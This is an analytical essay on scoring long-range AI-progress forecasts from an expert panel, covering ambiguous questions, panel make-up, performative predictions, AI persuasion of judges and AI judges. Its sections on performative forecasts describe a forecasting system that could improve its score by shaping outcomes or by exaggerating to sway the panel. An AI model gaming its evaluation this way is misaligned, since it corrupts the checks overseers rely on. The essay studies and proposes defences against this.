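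The difference can be much larger. Suppose a forecaster sees a 51% chance of a sudden transformation that the whole panel would call "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress, in which case no panelist would. The best answer is 51% under squared error and 100% under absolute error. If the chance of transformation fell to 49%, the first answer would drop to 49% and the second to zero.

The same calculation in reverse shows why readers can't turn the 23% into a probability. If the panel's members shared the first forecaster's expectations of the voters (90% and 20%), a predicted share of 23% would imply only a 4% chance of rapid progress, since (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.04. If they expected 60% of voters to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 10% otherwise, it would imply 26%. The panel's members gave no figures for these expectations, so both readings are possible.

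It's also unclear which question the experts thought they were answering. The question's text runs to more than three pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had given his own probability of each scenario instead of a vote share. If every member thought like the first forecaster, but half correctly gave the vote share they expected, 36%, and half gave their own probability, 23%, the average would be about 30%, which answers neither question.

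Even careful members couldn't be sure how the institute would score them. It generally scores single-number forecasts by squared error. But according to the question, the institute would collect these forecasts using an intersubjective method, and the institute hadn't chosen one.

### Why ask for a vote share at all

The institute's main defence was that it wanted to learn who forecasts well. A forecast of the vote can be scored even if experts still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a plain probability of rapid progress could not be. A member of the institute also argued that the question usefully separates people's personal views from their view of the field. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still forecast accurately what the other panel members will say.

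A critic replied that a single number can't separate uncertainty about AI progress from uncertainty about how the panel will vote. Two people with very different beliefs about AI might both answer 50%, one because they think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will agree on whatever happens, and the other because they think the panelists will vote at random.

The institute is right that it needs some way to score the forecasts, but the critics are right that 23% was the wrong number to report as the experts' view of AI. The author of one critique suggested asking for three things:

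- the probability of each scenario
- the probability that each scenario will get the most votes
- the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid

The organisers could score only the second answer, using the Brier score in 2030, but the first would show readers what the experts believed. To relate the first answer to a predicted vote share, the organisers would also have to ask what share would choose "rapid" if progress weren't rapid, because the example shows how much those mistaken votes can matter.

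It is hard to add questions to a survey that already takes experts a median of 44 minutes. AI systems could answer the extra questions in almost no time, so anyone storing AI forecasts for a later panel could collect all four answers to every question.

The critics acknowledged that their objection concerned only one of 18 questions, and an author of the paper replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. Both points are fair, but the scenario question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. The paper also used it to contrast the panel's views with those of AI company leaders, who expect human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

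Researchers from the institute and several universities gave better instructions in a later survey of economists, AI specialists and the public. They told respondents to consider any uncertainty about both what AI will be able to do in 2030 and how much experts will disagree about a given level of ability.

Some of its other questions asked for the probability of a particular result from a future panel. One asked how likely it is that the median member will agree that a household robot on the market can do at least four chores from a list of five that includes laundry and cooking basic meals. The same robot has to match the median person on all four in more than 99% of attempts. The median member agrees with a yes-or-no statement when a majority does, so this is an ordinary event forecast that the Brier score can handle.

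Another question in that survey also asks about the median member's view, but of a much more loosely worded statement, that leading AI systems generally carry out people's requests correctly, avoid obvious harms and need minimal oversight for most tasks. Voters with identical evidence could disagree about what "generally", "obvious", "minimal" and "most" mean. The robot question is less ambiguous, although voters could still disagree about what counts as a basic meal.

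### Experts who disagree about the present

People in the argument about the 23% also disagreed about how to read the scenarios. One critic thought the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, and put the chance of AI having all the capabilities it describes by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. The critic cited Metaculus forecasters, who didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. But a LEAP author reported that some people had said AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another reader found this hard to believe, because the scenario includes songs as good as a major label's releases and an assistant as competent as a person on any well-defined task of an hour or less.

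These people disagreed about AI systems that they could all use in late 2025. They might well disagree again in a 2030 vote, and a vote for "slow" could mean several different things. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between what AI can do and what it routinely does. Part of it comes from the phrase "best matching". Some readers treated the slow scenario as a list of minimum requirements, but the paper's author pointed out that it would also be the best match for a world with less progress than it describes.

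The scenarios cover many abilities that may not advance together. By 2030, AI might be better than every freelance programmer, as in the rapid scenario, and write publishable novels, as in the moderate one, while household robots still need help with the dishwasher, as in the slow one. A voter who gives each ability equal weight would probably choose "moderate". A scientist who cares most about research might choose "rapid", and a voter who thinks a scenario has to be true in every part would choose "slow". The result would depend largely on which abilities the voters considered important. According to the instructions, some abilities may advance faster than others, and members should choose the scenario that fits best overall.

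The institute tested versions of the question with a section on what AI can do now, but left it out to keep the survey short. Even one extra question, asking members in 2025 which scenario best matched the AI of that year, would have made the 2030 result easier to interpret. If 15% had already chosen "moderate" in 2025, an increase to 25% by 2030 would mean much less than an increase from zero. The answers would also identify members who read the scenarios very generously or very strictly, and the organisers could check whether those members' later votes followed the same pattern.

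Ambiguity sometimes becomes obvious before anyone votes. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, even after extensive checking. It asked what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. The institute collects a written explanation with every forecast, and these are a natural place to look for such misreadings. AI systems can also explain their forecasts, so organisers could read the explanations when storing them and rewrite any question that systems had interpreted differently.

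The format of an answer can also change forecasts greatly. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. When a critic raised this result, a LEAP co-author replied that it reflects the special difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That's probably true, so the effect should be much smaller on a question about three broad scenarios.

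### When a majority will say that AGI exists

The panel's longest-range question is how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. For this question, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

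Members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume the panel will eventually agree. Combining them with the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so by the experts' estimates, agreement becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

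The institute scores forecasts like these with a rule for quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The 25% quantile here is 2039, because the experts see a 25% chance of agreement by then. For a quantile with probability τ, a forecast x and an actual outcome y, the penalty is

τ(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

If the panel first agrees in 2045 that the AI exists, the penalties for the experts' three dates are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for 2039, 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for 2050 and 0.25 × 20 = 5 for 2065, which add up to 9. A forecaster who had said 2035, 2040 and 2050 would score 6.25, and lower is better. But if the same AI exists in 2045 and the panel doesn't agree until 2052, the experts' dates score 7.5 and the other forecaster's score 11.75, so a seven-year delay in the verdict reverses their order.

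The panel has good reasons to be slow. The definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single exception justifies a no vote. If a voter considers 300 occupations, is 99.5% sure that AI succeeds in each and treats the outcomes as independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of them is only 22%. Many voters will probably ignore the odd exception, but a strict voter and a relaxed one could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

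Voters will also have to know how well professionals worked in 2025. This fixed standard keeps the target from rising as people get better at their jobs with AI's help, and the scenario question uses 2025 for the same reason. By 2050, many voters won't have seen those professionals at work. The organisers could collect examples of strong professional work from 2025 now, such as legal briefs, audits and software, and store them for voters to compare with AI's work.

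A footnote in the published summary makes the definition less clear by referring to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This test is much harder in one way, because the system must beat the best person in a profession rather than someone at the 90th percentile, but easier in another, because it doesn't mention cost. The panel presumably saw the full definition, but a reader comparing these forecasts with someone else's could easily use the wrong one.

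A panel that votes repeatedly could also reach a majority by luck. Suppose that 45% of qualified experts think AGI exists, and a new random panel of 100 votes each year. The chance of a majority in any one year is about 13%, but the chance of at least one in ten years is about 76%. If the organisers required majorities in two consecutive years, the ten-year chance would fall to about 14%. The risk of a majority by luck is also lower if the same people vote every time, because their answers will change less from year to year.

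The question covers only commercially available systems, which voters can examine for themselves. The scenario question counts any capability that some AI system has, even if its developer hasn't released it. Staff at AI companies will know more about unreleased systems than anyone else on the panel, but Murphy and colleagues note that several members already skip questions they have inside information about. If those members also skip the 2030 vote, the panel will lose some of its best-informed voters and may choose "moderate" while a company has a system that fits the rapid scenario.

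### Who will vote

The institute plans to run its monthly surveys until 2028, so the votes in December 2030 and January 2031 will come about two years after that. Under the question texts, if the LEAP panel no longer exists or its make-up has changed a lot, the institute will recruit a new panel with the same mix of specialists for the scenario vote. For the vote on AI's limitations, it will first try reweighting members' answers to restore the old mix, and recruit a new panel only if that doesn't work.

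"The same mix" is ambiguous. The scenario question describes the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts. The question about limitations, from the next survey, gives roughly 30%, 20%, 15% and 35% for the same groups. The actual respondents in the first three surveys were 22%, 24%, 20% and 34%, and the institute weights the four groups equally when it reports experts' forecasts.

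Suppose that in 2030 the rapid scenario gets the votes of 40% of the computer scientists, 10% of the economists, 40% of the people from industry and 20% of the policy experts. Its overall share would be 30% with the first mix, 27% with the second, 26% with the actual mix and 27.5% with equal weights. These differences are small, and would probably be smaller in practice because the groups' forecasts have been so similar. Organisers should still name one set of weights in advance, if only to avoid an argument.

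Losing members could matter more than the mix of specialists. The panel's first three surveys involved 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, but only 264 of them completed both the first survey and the one in spring 2026. Members can skip surveys, and some may have joined after the first one, so these figures don't show how many left. Still, the voters in 2030 will mostly be the members who stayed, and they may not be typical of the original panel.

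The AGI question may need voters for several decades after the surveys end. More than half of the experts the institute wanted to represent were between 30 and 44. A panel member who was 37 in 2026 would be 61 in 2050 and 76 in 2065, so later votes will increasingly need people who haven't joined yet. The 2026 forecasters therefore had to predict the opinions of people who haven't been chosen.

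## Judges influenced by the AI forecasts they judge

Panelists who judge AI forecasts in 2040 or 2050 will have used AI systems for years, and some may have read those forecasts beforehand. This can distort scores in three ways. A published forecast can change events, for instance if funders read that AI will probably transform science and pay for the laboratories that make it happen. It can change the judges' beliefs, so that they see a transformation because the forecast led them to expect one. The forecaster and the judges can also make the same mistake if the judges rely on AI to read the evidence or are AI systems themselves.

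### Forecasts that change events

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it affects the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues brought the term into machine learning in 2020. Most work on scoring rules ignores this effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that nobody involved can influence the predicted event.

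Suppose AI has a 20% chance of transforming science by 2040 if a widely read system forecasts 0%, and every 10 points added to the forecast attract enough money to raise that chance by 4 points. After a forecast of x, the chance is 0.2 + 0.4x. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is one third, since 0.2 + 0.4 × ⅓ = ⅓. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point. But the system gets a better expected Brier score by forecasting 0% (0.200) than by forecasting one third (0.222).

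One part of the expected score, p(1 − p), depends only on the true chance p, so forecasters normally can't affect it. Here the system can lower it by making the event more predictable. Forecasting 0% adds a 0.04 penalty for being 20 points out, but it cuts p(1 − p) by more, from 0.222 to 0.160. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and describes a simple class of rules that doesn't reward it.

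Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, organisers can design a scoring rule under which the forecast that scores best is as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so it would not work for a probability forecast over LEAP's three scenarios.

Even for yes-or-no questions, such rules can be awkward to use. One that works in the example gives the system a score of e²⁰ˣ(1 + 20(1 − x)) after a yes and e²⁰ˣ(1 − 20x) after a no, where higher is better. Under this rule, the system's best forecast is about 37%, and the chance of a yes after that forecast is about 35%. But a correct forecast of 100% scores about 485 million and a correct forecast of 0% scores 1, so a few confident forecasts would determine the average score.

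A forecast can also make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a system warns of a 40% chance of a serious accident, and the government responds with measures that cut the chance to 5%. The system's expected score is 0.17. A rival that forecast 5% would do better, scoring about 0.05, although its forecast would have been badly wrong if nobody had heeded the warning. The panel can't correct for this by accurately reporting that no accident happened, because the organisers would also need to know what would have happened without the warning, and there is no record of that.

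Most stored forecasts will have no such effect, because few people will read any one of the hundreds of answers a benchmark collects. The problem is most plausible for forecasts about AI itself, because developers, investors and governments read them and can act on them.

### Forecasts that change the judges' minds

A forecast can influence the judges without changing anything else in the world. Suppose the panel would have given a probability u if nobody had shown it the forecast x, and that seeing the forecast moves it a fraction k of the way towards x. Its stated probability is then

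v = (1 − k)u + kx

and the forecaster's squared error becomes

(x − v)² = (1 − k)²(x − u)²

If a forecast moves the panel's verdict 30% of the way toward itself (k = 0.3), the forecaster receives only 0.7², or 49%, of the squared-error penalty it should. For example, if the uninfluenced panel would have said 40% and the forecast was 80%, the penalty should be 0.16. The influenced panel says 52%, so the penalty is 0.078.

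Influence on the judges can also change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose a second system said 10%, and the panel never saw its forecast. Against an uninfluenced panel, its penalty would be 0.09, lower than the first system's 0.16. Against the influenced panel, its penalty is 0.176 and it ranks below the first system. If the panel had seen both forecasts and moved 30% of the way towards their average, it would have said 41.5%, and the second system would have ranked higher, with a penalty of 0.099 compared with 0.148. Organisers who must show forecasts to the judges should therefore show all of them.

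Influence isn't always harmful. If the right answer was 80%, the panel's move from 40% to 52% brought the verdict closer to the truth, and the system deserved the smaller penalty. But the organisers can't tell whether the judges followed good or bad advice, because they were relying on the panel to find the right answer.

A majority verdict can magnify a forecast's influence on the judges. If 40% of a large pool of experts would vote yes, a random panel of nine has about a 27% chance of a yes majority. If the forecast raises the pool's share to 52%, that chance rises to about 55%.

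Influence on the panel also gives the system a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a panel would always be right if left alone, but a forecast of x moves its chance of saying yes 30% of the way towards x. When the true probability is p, the panel says yes with probability 0.7p + 0.3x, and the best forecast is 1.75p − 0.375. A system that believes 30% should forecast 15%, and one that believes 70% should forecast 85%. Below about 21% it should forecast zero, and above about 79% it should forecast 100%. Random errors by the panel have the opposite effect and reward hedging.

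The correction for panel errors fails here because it relies on fixed error rates, and forecasts change them. Suppose a panel that hasn't seen any forecasts has a false-alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 90%, and that seeing a forecast moves its chance of saying yes 30% of the way towards the forecast, as before. On a question whose true answer is no, the panel says yes 17% of the time after a forecast of 10%, and 38% of the time after a forecast of 80%. If the organisers measured the error rates without showing forecasts, an 80% forecast on such a question gets a corrected score of 0.486 on average. That is better than the 0.64 it would get against the truth, because the correction doesn't remove the errors caused by the forecast.

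### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers use the term "incorporation bias" for the inflated accuracy that results when the people who set the correct answer have seen the prediction under test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of testing whether a hand x-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The researchers would check the x-ray's prediction against whether surgeons operated, but the surgeons would have looked at the x-ray when deciding.

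That review found an extreme case in three studies of how well police evaluations detect drug impairment. The evaluations relied on a standard roadside sobriety test to decide whether someone was impaired, and the studies used the same test to establish whether the person really was. Similarly, if a panel adopted a forecast as its verdict, k would be 1 and the forecast would get a perfect score.

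*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* separates incorporation bias from diagnostic review bias, in which a doctor who knows that the test was positive searches the other evidence harder for signs of disease. Its example is a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an x-ray of the veins, without reporting whether the two were read independently. Similarly, panel members who knew that an AI system had given a forecast of 80% might search their evidence file harder for signs that science had changed.

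Both biases make a test look better than it is, and how much better depends on how heavily the doctors rely on it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test catches 70% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy. If doctors copy the test's result in 30% of cases and are right in all the others, the test will seem to catch 82% of the ill and clear 85% of the healthy.

Researchers often fail to prevent this. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors use to detect serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the test that researchers compared with procalcitonin was also part of the standard for deciding which babies were infected. This gave the comparison test an unfair advantage, like that of the system whose forecast the panel saw. Only two of the 18 studies reported whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other.

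### How far people follow AI advice

Experiments on professionals suggest that k can be large on the day a judge sees an AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

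In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI findings. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. The table's last two columns show how often readers rated those scans as clear, with each percentage based on 30 readings.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
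|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures exaggerate the harm somewhat, because the radiologists reached 80% with the help of correct suggestions. Still, even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong after bad advice. The brain-scan study is more encouraging about experts, whose ratings of clear scans didn't fall at all. Panel members will be experienced in their subjects, but nobody will have much practice at deciding whether AI has transformed a field.

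Warning people about AI advice doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from influencing them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice on chest x-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. This resembles Fischhoff's finding that people couldn't ignore an outcome when asked to.

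AI output can also change how sure people are without changing their judgments, a shift that a yes-or-no vote would not record. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output gave mixed reasons, including that it had pointed out something they had missed. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

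The closest evidence from forecasting itself comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), in which Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 for six numerical forecasts, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower for people using the superforecaster version and 28% lower for those using the overconfident one.

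The biased assistant's apparent success came largely from one confusing question about Bitcoin's computing power, where its very high numbers happened to help. In an unplanned analysis that excluded this question, individuals with the biased assistant still did better than the control group, but the error of their group's median forecast was 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for people with the good assistant. This is probably because the biased assistant pushed everyone in the same direction, so taking the median no longer cancelled their mistakes. That would be a serious problem for a panel whose members all consulted the same system.

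The value of k can't be estimated from the study, because the researchers didn't record what people would have said before consulting the assistant. The study does show that AI help can make people more accurate, so a panel that used AI might well reach better verdicts than one that didn't. But those verdicts would still be a poor test of the system that helped write them.

### One conversation and fourteen years

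All of these experiments measured people's answers right after they saw the AI's. The best evidence on how long AI's influence lasts comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again.

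AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and were paid for research. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up.

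These results allow a rough guess at k. If a person starts at 40 and the AI argues for 100, a shift of 12.9 points is 22% of the distance, and one of 1.9 points is 3%. If a forecaster influenced its judge that much, its measured error would be about 62% of its real error on the day and 94% some months later. The results measure agreement with a policy, not a probability, and these systems were trying to persuade, so the figures for a stored forecast could be quite different.

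The decay suggests that a forecast someone read once in 2026 will hardly affect their vote in 2040, but that one they read on the morning of the vote might affect it a lot. The effect is harder to assess for a judge who talks to AI systems every day for fourteen years. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and they leave that question to future research. Even with decay, a small shift that lasts for months could build up if each conversation pushed in the same direction.

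The experiments also suggest that AIs persuade people by making many checkable claims. Unrestricted systems made about 37 per conversation, and the effect of a conversation closely tracked the number of claims. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. These results are a good reason not to give the panel pages of reasoning with each forecast. If members have to see any reasoning, a few sentences would be safer.

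The participants were members of the public discussing policy, not specialists judging their own field. AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

An AI company could affect the verdict on its own forecasts without trying to. If most panelists used its chatbot to follow the news, they would have absorbed its view of AI progress from the same product whose forecasts they were scoring. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it can decide which positions it will argue for.

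### AI systems as judges

Judges and forecasters can also share mistakes without either influencing the other, as in the earlier example of the misleading laboratory announcements. They would probably share more mistakes if AI systems did the judging.

Several people want AI systems to judge forecasts, because expert panels are slow and expensive. In January 2025, Gooen, who proposed scoring forecasts against experts' probabilities, published a post on using AI to resolve forecasting questions. In one version of the idea, the question "Will AI have transformed science by 2040?" becomes "Will a named AI system, averaged over 20 runs, conclude in 2040 that AI has transformed science?" Forecasters could give the system invented accounts of 2040 and see how it ruled, which they can't do with a panel of strangers. Organisers could also use such a system to check human judges, and review any who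 disagreed with it unusually often.

AI agents already resolve short-range forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them some months later. Their employer, FutureSearch, reports that the agents had trouble establishing that something had *not* happened, especially if the event was an obscure official decision that might have left no trace online. Opus 4.5 checked facts against archived copies of web pages, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on the short extracts in search results. A judge in 2040 would have to search fourteen years of old web pages, many of which will have disappeared.

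Organisers would have to choose between an AI judge from 2026 and one from 2040. For prediction markets, the investment firm a16z crypto suggests recording the exact model and its instructions on a blockchain when the question opens, so that nobody can change the rules later. Forecasters would then know which model would judge them. But a model frozen in 2026 would have to judge events that its training data didn't cover, and it would have been trained on much the same text as the systems it was judging. The training data of a model built in 2040 would cover those events, but it might also include the old forecasts, years of commentary on them and a great deal of text written by earlier AI systems.

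The main objection to an AI judge is that it would share training data with the forecaster. Imagine 100 questions whose true answer is always no, and a system that forecasts 90% on 20 of them, because of misleading articles in its training data, and 10% on the rest. Its average Brier score against the truth would be 0.17. An AI judge trained on the same articles might answer yes to those 20 questions, and the system would then score 0.01. A human panel that made 20 mistakes at random would give it about 0.27. Both judges are right 80% of the time, so tests of how well AI graders match experts can't show whether the graders' mistakes coincide with the forecaster's.

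*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated a similar problem in medicine, comparing two tests by checking both against an imperfect standard. The estimated difference between the tests was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's weren't. If this carries over to forecasting, an AI judge might rank AI systems fairly well as long as they all share its errors to the same degree. It would be much less suitable for comparing AI systems with human forecasters, whose errors are different. Using another company's model as the judge may not help much, since the three companies' models in the hospital study tended to make the same mistakes.

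### Keeping the judges independent

The easiest protection is to seal the forecasts until the panel gives its verdict. If nobody reads a forecast before then, it can't change events or sway the panel. Organisers can show that they haven't edited the forecasts by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered it. But nobody can act on a sealed forecast, which is a serious drawback if it contains a good warning. A compromise is to publish a random half of the forecasts and seal the rest. If the published forecasts later score better than the sealed ones by more than chance would explain, publication probably changed either the events or the judges.

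Sealing a forecast hides it from the judges, but the AI that made it may be giving millions of people the same opinion every day. A judge in 2040 could hold the AI's view in detail without ever seeing the forecast.

Organisers who want the panel to see the forecasts can record its answers first. Each member would study the file, commit to a probability, read the forecast and answer again. The first answer would decide the score, and the difference between the two answers would show how far the member moved. A member who goes from 40% to 49% after reading a forecast of 70% has moved 30% of the way to the forecast, so k is 0.3. This measures only the influence of reading the forecast that day. If years of conversations with AI had led the member to 40%, the organisers would still count that answer as independent.

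Randomly assigning members to see or not see the forecasts gives a cleaner comparison, because some people change their answers simply from thinking about a question twice. But it takes a large panel. With 339 members in two equal groups, the difference between the groups' vote shares on one question has a standard error of about 5 points, so a shift from 40% to 52% would be barely detectable. Smaller effects would need many questions. The method also fails if the AI's view is already common opinion, because both groups would give the same answers and the organisers might wrongly conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

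It might help to record experts' standards now, before AI's influence grows. In 2026, experts could read ten short descriptions of possible laboratories in 2040 and say in which of them AI had transformed science. The 2040 panel would judge the same descriptions. If it said yes to eight and the earlier experts had said yes to four, the meaning of "transformed" would have shifted, though the organisers couldn't tell whether AI had caused this or standards had changed for some other reason. AI has influenced the 2026 experts too, but they have had far less exposure to it than their successors will have.

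Of these checks, only anchor questions can expose a false belief that everyone shares. Organisers could choose questions whose true answer is no, then compare the panel's verdicts on those to which AI systems gave an 80% chance of yes and those to which they gave 10%. If the panel wrongly says yes to 38% of the first group and 17% of the second, its errors rise with the forecasts, and dividing the 21-point gap by the 70 points between the forecasts gives a k of 0.3. The forecasts may have influenced the panel, or the panel and the AI systems may have relied on the same sources. Either would invalidate a correction that used a single false-alarm rate.

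Fifty questions in each group would be enough to detect a gap that large. But only about a fifth of a well-calibrated system's 80% forecasts turn out to be wrong, so the organisers would need roughly 250 such forecasts to find 50 wrong ones. They would also need records that AI systems hadn't compiled, which may be harder to find in 2040 than they are now.
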